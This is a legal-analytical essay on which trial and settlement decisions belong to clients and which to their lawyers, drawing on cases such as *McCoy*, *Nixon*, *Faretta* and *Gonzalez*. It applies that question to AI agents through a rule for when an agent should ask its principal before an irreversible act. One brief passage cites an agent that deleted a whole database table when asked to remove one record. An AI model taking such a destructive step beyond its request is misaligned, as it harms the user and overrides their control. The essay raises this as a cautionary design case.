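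A guilty plea always gives up the trial, but it need not include a confession. In *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970), Henry Alford pleaded guilty to second-degree murder to avoid a possible death sentence, while telling the judge that he had killed nobody. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a guilty plea usually combines an admission with consent to judgment without a trial, but it upheld Alford's plea without the admission. This supports the waiver view over the idea that clients decide their pleas because a plea is a confession and they have a right to speak for themselves.

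### What the parties give up by settling

Suppose a woman slips in a shop, sues, and settles for $30,000. She signs a release that ends her claim, so she can't sue the shop again for the same fall, even if she needs a second operation next year. She also gives up the trial at which a jury might have awarded her more. The shop gives up its chance to make her prove that the floor was unsafe. It usually pays without admitting fault, just as Alford pleaded guilty without admitting the crime.

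On this view, a lawyer can bargain over a client's claim, but only the client can give it up, because it belongs to her. A customer who accepts an arbitration clause, as an AI agent might do on a user's behalf, similarly gives up a court hearing, but for disputes that have not yet arisen.

In an ordinary civil case, no judge questions the parties about what they are giving up. A lawyer can also lose a client's claim without the client waiving it. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), a lawyer failed to attend a pretrial conference, the judge dismissed his client's injury suit, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand. *Hill* cites that case for the principle that a lawyer's acts bind the client. The article *Away from Waiver* calls the loss of a constitutional right without a deliberate choice a forfeiture. Requiring consent to a settlement protects a client from a lawyer who gives up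 her claim on purpose, but not from one who neglects it.

The view also has trouble explaining why a lawyer needs the client's agreement to reject an offer. Rejecting a plea offer leaves all of the client's trial rights intact, and nobody has a right to be offered a deal. Yet the lawyer must pass on formal offers and, Hamilton notes, can't refuse one without the client's agreement. The same goes for a settlement offer. Supporters can answer that owning a right includes the power to give it up, much as the right to a lawyer includes the right to refuse one, so a lawyer who blocks a waiver takes control of the right just as much as one who makes it. That answer is reasonable, but it extends the view to any decision about whether to use a right, including many that lawyers make every day.

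### *Florida v. Nixon*

Joe Elton Nixon had confessed in detail to kidnapping and killing a woman. His lawyer, Michael Corin, thought contesting guilt was hopeless and, like McCoy's lawyer, hoped candour would win the jury's trust before sentencing. He explained this plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither approved nor objected. Corin told the jury that Nixon was guilty. The New York Times reported that at sentencing he relied on Nixon's low IQ, possible brain damage and history of mental instability, but the jury recommended death.

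The Florida Supreme Court treated the concession as equivalent to a guilty plea, which would have required Nixon's explicit consent. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in 2004, according to the transcript, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor opened by asking whether the concession was "the functional equivalent of a guilty plea", and Florida's lawyer said it was not.

The Court agreed. Ginsburg, who later wrote the Court's opinion in *McCoy*, compared what a defendant loses by pleading guilty with what he loses when his lawyer concedes guilt at trial. After a guilty plea there is no trial and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything, but Nixon kept all the ordinary trial rights, and the state still had to present its evidence. According to Oyez (2004), an online archive of Supreme Court cases, Corin would have needed Nixon's consent for a formal plea but could concede guilt as long as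 he had told Nixon about the strategy.

The contrast between *Brookhart* and *Florida v. Nixon* shows the waiver view most clearly. The lawyer in *Brookhart* admitted nothing but gave up most of his client's trial, and the Court found that he had gone too far. In *Nixon*, the Court allowed the lawyer, Corin, to concede his client's guilt while leaving the trial in place.

Those rights may have been worth little once Nixon's own lawyer had told the jury that Nixon was guilty. Verdict's *Do Defendants Have the Right to Make Bad Decisions?* (2018) raised a similar point while *McCoy* was pending. Robert McCoy had a right to make the government prove its case, however futile, yet his lawyer told the jury that he had relieved the prosecutor of the burden of proof.

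The Court could not easily have based *McCoy* on this view and kept *Nixon*. The prosecutor had the same legal burden in both trials, and each lawyer made it easier to meet by conceding guilt. If conceding guilt waives the right to make the state prove its case, Nixon's silence could not have been enough, because courts do not presume that a silent defendant has waived such a right. The Court relied instead on McCoy's protests and his authority to decide the objective of his defense.

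| Case | Did anyone admit guilt? | Did the client keep a full trial? | What the lawyer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alford* | No | No | The client's own plea |
| *Brookhart* | No | No | The client's agreement |
| *Nixon* | The lawyer did | Yes | To tell the client about the plan |
| *McCoy* | The lawyer did | Yes | To obey the client's objection |

Whether the client kept a full trial explains the results in *Alford*, *Brookhart* and *Nixon*, but it cannot explain why McCoy won.

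### Testifying and staying silent

A defendant has both a right to testify and a right to stay silent, and using one at trial means giving up the other. Either choice waives a right, so on this view the decision should be his. This matches the rule that a lawyer may neither force a client to testify nor stop a client who wants to.

Courts do not apply this view strictly in practice. Metzger (2013), in *Fear of Adversariness*, notes that the Supreme Court has refused to require trial judges to explain such rights to defendants or to confirm that a lawyer has the client's consent. A defendant who says nothing may not know that he could have insisted on testifying. He has then waived nothing under *Johnson*'s definition, but the trial continues without his testimony. McCoy did not have to show that his lawyer's decision probably affected the verdict. Metzger writes that a defendant who complains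 afterwards that his lawyer stopped him from testifying generally has to show this.

Testimony also makes it hard to identify the client's decisions by asking whether a right is at stake, because one is at stake whether or not he testifies. In New York a suspect can testify before the grand jury, the citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a charge. A defendant named Hogan did not get to, because his lawyer decided against it. According to *What Public Defenders Don't (Have to) Tell Their Clients*, the court held that the decision was the lawyer's and avoided ruling squarely on his failure to consult Hogan first. Hogan's reasons for wanting to speak for himself, and the risks of doing so, were as great as any trial defendant's.

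Hogan's right came from a state statute, and Michael Hill's 180 days came from an agreement between states, but lawyers also give up constitutional rights without asking the client. A rule that only constitutional rights need a personal waiver would therefore still not describe what lawyers do.

### Rights that lawyers give up every day

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to confront the witnesses against him and a right to compel witnesses to appear for him. A lawyer who chooses not to question a witness, or not to call one, is deciding not to use one of these rights.

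Berger (2016), in *The Constitutional Limits of Client-Centered Decision Making*, describes a case from his own practice, with some facts changed to protect the client. The client faced at least ten to twenty years for a gunpoint robbery and insisted on calling a woman who had been with him at a bar that night. She would have testified that he left about fifteen minutes before the robbery, which took place two blocks away. Her testimony would have been the only evidence besides the victim's identification that put him near the scene. Berger explained this twice and refused to call her, and the client threatened to stab him with a pen. Almost any lawyer would have refused too, but the right to call witnesses belonged to the client, who had done everything he could to keep it.

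In *Gonzalez* the client had even less say. Homero Gonzalez, on trial in Texas for drug offences, needed an interpreter. His lawyer agreed at the bench that a magistrate judge, who lacks the life tenure of a full federal judge, could oversee jury selection. Nobody asked Gonzalez, and the Supreme Court upheld the lawyer's agreement even though it assumed that he had not heard or understood the exchange. *Hill* had already explained how such a waiver can count as knowing, since on many trial matters the law treats the client as knowing whatever the lawyer knows. This keeps *Johnson*'s definition in form, but now the lawyer is the one who knows about the right and means to give it up.

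Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority in *Gonzalez*, defended this partly by arguing that lawyers have no time to clear every choice with the client during a trial. He added that the client might not follow the explanation. As with the activist, lack of time is a poor reason for letting the lawyer decide whether to challenge a search. The difficulty of explaining the choice is not a much better reason, since whether to ask the judge to exclude what the police found is no harder to explain than the choice between a judge and a jury, which the client makes.

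### Which rights are fundamental

The usual reply to this view is that only fundamental rights need the client's own waiver. Scalia argued in *Gonzalez* that no one could say what makes a right fundamental. Courts often call a right personal to the accused, but this does not help much, because the right to confront one's accusers also sounds personal.

The difficulty of a decision is also a poor guide to whether only the client can make it. Berger cites courts in Georgia and Wisconsin that let lawyers decide whether to ask for a jury instruction on a less serious crime, because the choice is legally complex. But a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty has to weigh the same possible verdicts, along with everything else that could happen at trial.

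Harlan's distinction in *Brookhart* works better. On this reading, the client has to agree before the lawyer gives up a whole procedure, but not before the lawyer gives up one of the steps inside it. A lawyer can give up the questioning of one witness because the rest of the trial still protects the client. The judge is there, the prosecutor must prove the case, and the lawyer can challenge the next witness. Someone who pleads guilty, goes without a lawyer, gives up the jury or drops the appeal loses an entire safeguard, and someone who settles gives up the whole case. The distinction also fits *Hill*, where the lawyer agreed to one late date, not to unlimited delay.

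This view does not fit testimony. A defendant who stays off the stand gives up one witness, though usually the one who matters most to him, and the rest of the trial goes on. Berger reports that in *Virgin Islands v. Weatherwax* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands accepted that testifying and waiving a jury can be strategic choices, but thought them "so personal and crucial to the accused's fate" that the client should make them. The court was relying on what the accused stood to lose from the decision, rather than on the fact that he was waiving a right.

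## The view that high stakes or permanence decide who chooses

The court in *Weatherwax* left testifying and the choice of a jury to the accused because so much of his fate depended on them. That reason doesn't depend on a theory of goals or waivers, and it has two versions. One is that the person who will suffer from a bad decision should make it. The other is that an agent should get the principal's agreement before taking an irreversible step. The two versions usually leave the same decisions to the principal, but they can differ because a small loss can be permanent and a large one can sometimes be repaired.

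### *Faretta v. California*

Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Anthony Faretta with grand theft. He asked to defend himself because he thought the public defender's office had too many cases. The judge told him he was making a mistake but provisionally agreed. Several weeks later the judge tested him, asking among other things how many exceptions the rule against hearsay (second-hand evidence) had. The judge was not satisfied with Faretta's answers and put a public defender in charge of the whole defence. The jury convicted Faretta, and the judge sent him to prison.

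In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a state cannot force a lawyer on a defendant who knowingly chooses to do without one. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the right to defend belongs to the accused, "for it is he who suffers the consequences if the defense ..." The Court accepted that most defendants would do better with a lawyer, but answered, "Personal liberties are not rooted in the law of averages." Faretta's grasp of the hearsay rule therefore did not matter, as long as he understood the risk he was taking. Justice Blackmun dissented, calling this a constitutional right "to make a fool of himself" (quoted in *The Right to Defend Pro Se in Criminal Proceedings*).

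One argument for Stewart's position is that an agent who won't suffer the consequences of a mistake may care too little about avoiding it, or may care more about something else. The only English court Stewart found that had forced lawyers on defendants was the Star Chamber, an arm of royal power that Parliament abolished in 1641. It ignored a defendant's answer to the charges unless a lawyer had signed it, and lawyers who signed something offensive risked fines or prison. In 1637 one of William Prynne's assigned lawyers refused to sign his answer and the other signed too late, presumably to protect themselves. The court treated Prynne as having confessed and had him branded on the cheeks. A modern lawyer doesn't face that risk, but doesn't serve the client's sentence either, and an AI agent that books the wrong flight loses nothing.

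Colb's *When Exercising One's Autonomy Clashes With One's Best Interests* describes a patient with heart disease who refuses bypass surgery. The surgeon may not operate, whether the patient thinks heart disease is a myth or has a sensible plan to change his diet. But the patient cannot demand a harmful operation, and a client cannot make a lawyer mock a murder victim in front of the jury. Much like a principal under an objection rule, the patient can veto what a professional does to him but cannot command it.

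Bearing the consequences doesn't by itself determine which decisions belong to the client, though, because the client also bears the consequences of the lawyer's decisions. Faretta would have served the sentence that followed from a badly chosen witness or a feeble closing speech. Stewart wrote that only the defendant's consent, given when he accepts a lawyer, can justify the lawyer's power to make binding decisions about strategy. This consent was weak for poor defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that in California they could not choose their appointed lawyer, who had the final say on all but a few matters of strategy. The state's courts would not overturn a conviction for bad lawyering unless it had made the trial "a farce or a sham".

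So the stakes view has to depend on how much a particular decision puts at risk and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

A principal can overrule a reversible decision later and lose little. When the agent's act is final, the principal has a say only if the agent asks first. Several of the client's decisions are final in this way.

A defendant in federal court can withdraw a guilty plea for any reason until the judge accepts it. Between then and sentencing he needs a "fair and just reason". After sentencing he can attack the plea only through an appeal or a separate challenge to the conviction. Courts treat a settlement as a contract and may reopen it for fraud, but rarely because one side now thinks it accepted too little. A defendant who misses the deadline for an appeal usually loses the right to appeal for good. Testimony is hard to undo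 for a different reason, because jurors may remember an answer even after a judge tells them to disregard it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, make a similar distinction between chatbots and AI agents. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's payment or submitted form has effects that continue whatever the agent does next, and later steps may build on the mistake. They cite a case where a user asked an agent to "get rid of" one record and it deleted a whole database table.

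### The economists' argument for waiting

Economists have explained why permanence should make even someone who doesn't mind risk hesitate. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that when a project's environmental costs are uncertain, efficient policy will generally restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument as a landowner's choice between preserving land and permanently developing it, now or later. If she preserves it now, she can still develop it later, when she knows more about what it is worth. She will undervalue preservation if she ignores what she is going to learn and uses only today's expected values.

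*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a numerical example. A firm can build a factory for $800, which it can never recover. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now gives an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today. Building now gives up the option to wait and so lowers the firm's expected profit by $86.

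That $86 is the value of learning about the price minus the cost of waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of learning from the value of merely postponing. On Pindyck's figures, a firm that waited a year and learned nothing would expect only $273, because its profits would start later. The delay therefore costs about $27, and learning about the price is worth nearly $114.

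Waiting is sometimes the wrong choice. Pindyck notes that a firm that must build now or never should build now, since it has no option to lose. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should also build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would be worth more than the chance to back out. And if the firm would learn nothing by waiting, it has no reason to wait. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* applies the same point to public projects, where delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that the extra value Arrow and Fisher had found can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole.

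An agent that waits can learn something the landowner cannot, because it can ask its principal. The economists' argument therefore supports asking before an irreversible act only if the agent would learn something new from the answer.

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from these works that software designed to maximise expected results will commit too early because it treats each decision as a one-off. This is a fair warning about a badly designed agent. But Fisher's landowner also maximises expected benefits, and she waits because she takes into account what she will learn by waiting.

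### When an agent should ask

The two views combine into one rule for an agent deciding whether to act or ask. Let *p* be the chance that the principal would reject the act, *L* the loss that the principal could not recover if the agent did it anyway, and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and any delay. Acting without asking costs the principal *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c* and avoids the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

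*p* × *L* > *c*

The rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove an equivalent rule for AI agents, under which an agent acts alone only if its confidence that the principal would agree is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. Any other threshold leaves the principal worse off on average.

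Suppose an AI agent books travel for someone whose attention is worth $2 per question.

| Ticket | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 5% | $5 | $0.25 | Books |
| Non-refundable | 5% | $400 | $20 | Asks |
| Non-refundable, from an agent that knows the user better | 0.4% | $400 | $1.60 | Books |

The rule depends on how much the principal could lose for good and how likely that loss is, so neither the size of a transaction nor its finality is enough on its own to justify a question. A $4,000 refundable fare may put only a $5 fee at risk. A $15 bus ticket is a permanent purchase, but at the same 5% its *p* × *L* is at most $0.75.

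Agents can also make *L* smaller. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks business trips after a meeting moves. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is at most $200. Otherwise it must ask, but it may first place a hold on a fare and release it if nobody approves. The hold costs almost nothing to undo and keeps the price from rising while the agent waits for an answer.

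If the agent can't hold the fare, delay can make *c* large. If the fare will probably rise by $60 before the user wakes up, asking costs $62, and the agent should buy the non-refundable ticket even at *p* = 5%. The agent is in the same position as Pindyck's now-or-never firm. This is the rule's least comfortable result, because the user loses a say by being asleep.

Agents can try other sources before asking the principal. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches, for example through old messages, an agent should allow before asking a person. In one worked example, the agent should ask at once if the fee for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

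The simple rule assumes that the answer is right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a weaker AI system deciding whether to pass a task to a stronger one. The test at the last step becomes (*p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the weaker system is wrong and *e* is the chance that the answer it gets is wrong. By this test, a lawyer has reason to ask a client about his own values but not about what a jury will do.

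### Estimating the chance of refusal

Whether the agent asks depends on *p*, the chance that the user will correct it, and the agent usually estimates *p* itself. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases this estimate on its own uncertainty. If it gives 97% to its top guess about what the user wants, it assumes a 3% chance of correction. An agent that is confident for bad reasons will therefore fail to ask when it should.

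DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and choose between acting on the prediction and handing the case to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Most of the models were smaller or older than today's best, and training one of them to reason explicitly about the trade-off made its choices almost perfect. But the researchers had told that model how accurate its predictions were likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell from 100% to about 84%.

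In the travel example, an agent that believes *p* is 0.4% when it is really 5% buys the non-refundable ticket without asking. This saves the user the $2 cost of a question but costs them $20 on average.

Tests of the approach have given mixed results. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that considers the possible answers to each question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On tasks that included choosing a flight for someone based on their past choices, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a related method on models up to GPT-6 Astra and found that an agent with a fixed limit on interruptions scored three to four points higher in reward for the same burden on the user. But the method it tested weighed how much an answer would clarify the request,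 not how much harm a mistake would do, so the result is weak evidence against a rule that includes *L*.

### Whether a perfect predictor would have to ask

Under this rule, the principal has less say as the agent gets better at predicting. The $400 ticket is the same in the second and third rows of the table, but the user loses the choice in the third because the agent has got to know them. If *p* reached zero, the agent would never ask, however large or permanent the decision.

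Lawyers do not gain authority in this way. Under *McCoy*, the choice was the client's even if his lawyer had judged the odds correctly. But the ruling is not quite a counterexample, because the lawyer's skill was in predicting the jury. He didn't need to predict McCoy's wishes, because McCoy had angrily told him not to concede. So *p* was close to 100%, and the rule would also have stopped him.

A guilty plea is a better test of the rule. Suppose that wrongly pleading a client guilty would do $1 million of harm and that a prison visit to ask him costs $500. Under the rule, the lawyer should ask unless *p*, the chance that the plea would be wrong, is 0.05% or less. No lawyer knows a client that well, so in practice the rule and the law give the same result. But if a lawyer did, the rule would allow the plea without a visit, and no court would accept it.

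Defenders of the principal's choice can reply that no agent predicts a person's values perfectly. Dong and colleagues point out that a better model cannot supply a budget or a departure time that the user never mentioned. Past behaviour can fill some of these gaps, but people change their minds, and an agent that has stopped asking will be slow to notice. The simple rule also counts only the present decision. For the ticket in the third row of the table, asking costs 40 cents more than it saves. If the answer would be worth more than 40 cents in total over the next twenty bookings, the agent should ask anyway.

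That reply weakens as agents improve. A more durable one is that people want to make some choices themselves, apart from the results. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what participants believed about their chances, they would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 65% of the time, and on average gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that people valued a gamble more when it came from keeping a decision than when an identical gamble came from delegating it.

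These experiments used small sums, and participants may have bet on themselves partly out of pride. Neither experiment involved an agent that could predict the participant's own choice. Still, they suggest adding a term *d* for the value of choosing, so that the agent asks when *p* × *L* + *d* > *c*. With this term, the agent should ask the question in the third row if the user would pay more than 40 cents to choose the flight. For most people who hand over their travel bookings, *d* is probably near zero for an ordinary trip and much higher for a honeymoon.

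Weighing the value of making the choice against other goods will satisfy followers of Mill but not of Kant. The formal work on AI agents is also compatible with Kant's view. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no pure information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorisation, nor the value of its later actions. An agent that could perfectly predict the answer would not change its beliefs on hearing it, but the answer could change its authorisation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian likewise distinguish an agent that lacks information from one that lacks authority. If a manager asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company has two Sarahs, the agent needs to know which one the manager means. If the next step would bind the company and nobody has approved it, the agent needs permission, even if it knows what the manager would say.

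Li adds that some decisions need a person who will answer for them, however capable the system is. A diagnosis signed by a doctor differs from the same words produced by software because the doctor has accepted responsibility for it. Similarly, a user who has approved a purchase cannot later complain that they weren't asked.

Even an agent that predicted the principal's choices perfectly would therefore have to ask where the principal's agreement itself matters, though not necessarily each time. The principal can give standing authority, which is advance permission for a whole class of actions, such as booking any flight under $500 that the agent expects the principal to like. This resembles the client's consent at the outset, which Stewart said justified the lawyer's power over strategy. Within that class, better prediction makes the agent more useful without taking a decision away from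 the principal.

### Lawyers' own grave and final decisions

Both views have difficulty explaining the decisions that lawyers make alone. Suppose the police search a man's car unlawfully and find a kilogram of cocaine. If his lawyer persuades the judge to exclude it, the prosecutor probably has no case. In federal court the lawyer must normally file this request, called a suppression motion, before trial, and a judge will not consider a late one without good cause. If the lawyer never files it, the client may spend ten more years in prison and will rarely get another chance to raise the issue. The lawyer decides whether to file the motion, even though that decision can be as serious and as final as a guilty plea.

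In *Kimmelman v. Morrison* (1986), a lawyer in a New Jersey rape case learned only during the trial that the police had taken a bedsheet from his client's flat without a warrant, because he had never asked to see the prosecution's evidence. The judge refused to consider his late objection. The Supreme Court allowed the client to argue that his lawyer had been incompetent. That argument does not help a client whose competent lawyer decides against a motion to exclude evidence for a sound reason, even if the decision leads to a loss the client would never have accepted.

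Clients also control some decisions that are minor or reversible. A defendant facing a $100 fine makes his own plea, and the Michigan Supreme Court protected Klungle's claim of innocence on a minor trespass charge. The defendant also decides whether to give up a jury, though he can often change his mind if he asks the judge well before trial.

| Decision | Much at stake? | Hard to undo? | Who decides |
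|---|---|---|---|
| Plea to a serious charge | Yes | Yes | Client |
| Plea to a minor charge | Usually not | Yes | Client |
| Giving up a jury | Often | Not until shortly before trial | Client |
| Not filing a suppression motion | Often | Yes | Lawyer |
| Not objecting to one question | Rarely | Yes | Lawyer |

A supporter could say that *p* is low for suppression motions, since nearly all clients want the cocaine excluded and will trust the lawyer about whether the motion can succeed. That is a good reason to file a promising motion without asking the client, but a poor reason to drop a motion without asking him, because a client facing ten years might well want to try one with a small chance. When the harm is that large and a conversation takes ten minutes, even a 1% chance that he would object is enough to require the conversation.

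The rule works better for decisions in the middle of a trial, when the delay of consulting the client would outweigh the value of most single objections. Brennan made nearly the same distinction in *Jones* when he accepted the lawyer's control of trial tactics but not of the issues on appeal. A lawyer who followed the rule would consult the client about suppression motions, the arguments on appeal and probably the basic line of defence, which would give clients a say in more decisions than American courts now do.

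## Whether any single principle explains the list

Suppression motions are hard to reconcile with the view that who chooses depends on how high the stakes are. Jury waiver poses a similar problem for the view that clients keep decisions about their goals. Testing every view against the same decisions helps to show which has the fewest exceptions.

### Fifteen decisions

The entries below describe an ordinary felony trial or, for settlement, an ordinary lawsuit. "Yes" means the decision usually has the feature. The column on rights separates giving up a whole protection, such as the jury, from giving up one step within it, such as the chance to question one witness. Agreed evidence is a fact or document that both sides' lawyers accept, so nobody has to prove it.

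| Decision | Sets a goal or speaks for the client? | What right does it give up? | Much at stake? | Hard to undo? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading guilty | Yes | Whole protection | Yes | Yes | Client |
| Giving up a jury | No | Whole protection | Yes | Only close to trial | Client |
| Testifying | Yes | One step | Yes | Yes | Client |
| Whether to appeal | Yes | Whole protection | Yes | Yes | Client |
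| Settling a lawsuit | Yes | Whole protection | Yes | Yes | Client |
| Going without a lawyer | Yes | Whole protection | Yes | Partly | Client |
| Maintaining innocence | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Client |
| Trial date | No | One step | No | No | Lawyer |
| Choice of judge for jury selection | No | One step | No | No | Lawyer |
| Suppression motion | No | One step | Yes | Yes | Lawyer |
| Cross-examination | No | One step | Sometimes | Yes | Lawyer |
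| Other witnesses | No | One step | Sometimes | Yes | Lawyer |
| Arguments on appeal | No | One step | Yes | Yes | Lawyer |
| Agreed evidence | No | One step | Sometimes | Yes | Lawyer |
| Conceding one element of a crime | Sometimes | None | Sometimes | Yes | Courts disagree |

Without the last row, the goals and expression principles misclassify only the jury row. They would do worse if the table included the basic line of defence, which lawyers choose. Israel thought in 1985 that the precedents left open whether a client could insist on claiming innocence and nothing else. The "no" entries for witnesses and cross-examination also assume that the client cares only about the verdict.

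The waiver view misclassifies all seven of the lawyer's decisions if giving up any right is enough to make a decision the client's, because each of them gives up some right. If only whole protections count, as Harlan suggested in *Brookhart*, it misclassifies only testimony and maintaining innocence. On a strict reading, it might also misclassify the suppression motion, since a lawyer who never files one gives up an entire hearing.

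Every decision on the client's list has high stakes, but so do suppression motions and arguments on appeal, and sometimes decisions about witnesses. Permanence is the least useful guide apart from the broad version of waiver, because most of what happens in a trial is hard to undo, including five of the seven decisions that lawyers make.

### Decisions that differ in one respect

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows who decides, so a good fit is weaker evidence. Pairs of decisions that are alike in most ways provide a better test, and Israel supplied two such pairs.

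A defendant may stay off the stand because cross-examination would reveal his old convictions. His lawyer may keep an alibi witness off the stand for the same reason. Both choices depend on how the jury will react, and both give up the use of a constitutional right. Yet the defendant decides whether he testifies, while the lawyer decides whether the witness does. The clearest difference is that the defendant would be telling his own story, which supports the expressive reason.

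The other pair concerns juries. A defendant may give up a jury because the judge seems more sympathetic. A lawyer may decide not to challenge a jury that officials picked in a discriminatory way, because the discrimination happened to produce sympathetic jurors. Both choices are guesses about who will be more sympathetic, and neither reveals much about the defendant's goals. But the defendant decides whether to have a jury, and the lawyer decides whether to object to its make-up. The difference is that only the defendant's choice gives up the whole protection.

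Insurance cases separate the client's financial stake from the other reasons for leaving a decision to the client. Suppose someone sues a Connecticut driver whose policy covers up to $100,000, and the insurer's lawyer settles for $40,000. The driver pays nothing, but he gives up a trial at which a jury might have found him blameless. *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* reports that Connecticut's version of Rule 1.2 treats him as having agreed to any settlement within the policy limits. He therefore has no say over giving up the trial when none of his money is at stake. However, the rule was partly a practical response to lawyers who work for insurers, who had complained that the usual requirement of client agreement was unworkable for them.

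### What the majority said in *Gonzalez*

Some judges and scholars think courts built the list out of practical needs and habit, so nobody should expect a principle behind it. Much of their evidence comes from *Gonzalez v. United States*, in which a defendant's lawyer let a magistrate judge run jury selection.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the case because federal appeals courts disagreed. The court in Atlanta required the defendant's own explicit consent, the court in New Orleans accepted the lawyer's consent, and the court in Boston let the magistrate judge go ahead unless the defendant or the lawyer objected. The Supreme Court could therefore have required consent, let the judge go ahead unless someone objected, or treated the choice as a tactical decision for the lawyer.

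The U.S. Supreme Court left the choice of judge to the lawyer. Kennedy gave reasons besides the shortage of time. Some judges question possible jurors themselves and others let the lawyers do it, so the best choice depends partly on how the lawyer likes to work. Kennedy also quoted the bar association's view that explaining many rights to "any but the most sophisticated client would be futile". But he accepted that practicality may not settle everything, because some basic choices may be so important that the lawyer must get the client's consent. His examples were Burger's four choices from *Jones*, again without explaining what made them important.

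The case is weaker evidence for practicality than it looks. *Voir Dire Jurisdiction* (2008), a Harvard Law Review comment, reports that Gonzalez had been in court six times before jury selection. Someone could have asked him through an interpreter on any of those days. Kennedy also relied on reversibility, one of the principles that a purely practical account is supposed to replace. He noted that a full federal judge could have corrected any mistake in jury selection before the trial began, whereas correction might be difficult or disruptive once a trial was under way.

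Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed to a law requiring a magistrate judge who tries a misdemeanour to carefully explain the defendant's right to a full federal judge and obtain his express consent. Gonzalez faced five felony counts and got no such explanation. Jury selection is only one part of a trial, which might justify some difference, but Kennedy relied mainly on Congress having worded the two provisions differently.

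### Scalia's objection

Scalia agreed with the result in *Gonzalez* but rejected the majority's distinction between tactical and fundamental decisions, which he called "vague" and based on "nothing more substantial than this Court's say-so". He thought any waiver could be tactical. A guilty plea usually is, since the defendant has to weigh the prosecutor's offer against better and worse results at trial. The only objective way he knew to rank rights was by whether the Constitution guarantees them.

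He also argued that the precedents were weaker than they appeared. In both *Hill* and *Nixon*, the Court mentioned decisions that need the client's own consent, then found that the decision before it was not one of them. Scalia would have let a lawyer waive any right that a defendant can waive, except the right to a lawyer, unless a statute or court rule required more. Such rules already exist for guilty pleas, and he did not object to them.

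Scalia's constitutional default would take less from clients than it seems to, because he wrote that a lawyer who acts over the client's objection loses authority for that act. Taken literally, this would let a client veto the waiver of any right, including the right to a suppression hearing, which is more than clients can do now. But it would not help a client like Gonzalez, who may not have known there was anything to object to.

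Law professor Mike Dorf replied the next day in Dorf on Law's *Justices Scalia and Thomas Go to the Mat*. He thought Scalia disliked the word "fundamental" because the Court had used it to protect contraception and abortion. He also thought federal criminal procedure was the best place for judges to make law, and that Congress could always change this rule. *Voir Dire Jurisdiction* favored action by Congress because the Court's case-by-case approach left too many questions open.

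Dorf gives a good answer to who may write the list, but it doesn't help decide what should be on it. Leaving the matter to statutes has the same limitation. Whoever drafted the federal rule on guilty pleas had some reason to cover pleas and not suppression motions. Scalia showed that the Court had not stated a convincing principle, but not that none exists. A legislature or company that writes a list for AI agents will have little precedent to copy and will need its own reasons.

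### Israel's balance of factors

Israel had made a similar complaint 23 years earlier, calling the Court's explanations "brief and conclusionary". He thought courts were really weighing how basic the right was, how much strategy the decision involved, whether asking the client would disrupt the case, how personal the decision was, and whether lawyers would still want to do defence work.

None of these principles explains the whole list. Disruption, for example, cannot explain why Barnes's lawyer had the final say on which arguments to raise on appeal, since there was time to ask him. And the decision whether to appeal belongs to the client, even though the court record does not show who decided when a lawyer fails to file.

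The most surprising factor is the lawyer's own embarrassment. Israel observed that a lawyer is not embarrassed by trying a weak case, because everyone assumes that the client wanted a trial. But a lawyer who calls a terrible witness looks incompetent, and can't tell the jury that the client insisted. He suggested that this concern might explain the short list as well as any other factor. It fits the client's control over the plea, the jury, testimony and the appeal, and the lawyer's control over witnesses, cross-examination and arguments on appeal. It does not fit the lawyer's control over the trial date or a promising suppression motion, since neither would embarrass anyone.

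Clients tend to keep the decisions that onlookers will attribute to them. This part of the explanation, which is close to the expressive reason, may carry over to AI agents.

A balance of five factors with no stated weights is hard to test because it could produce almost any list. It may describe how judges reasoned, but an agent facing a new kind of decision could not use it to work out whether to ask.

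### Two reasons that are each enough

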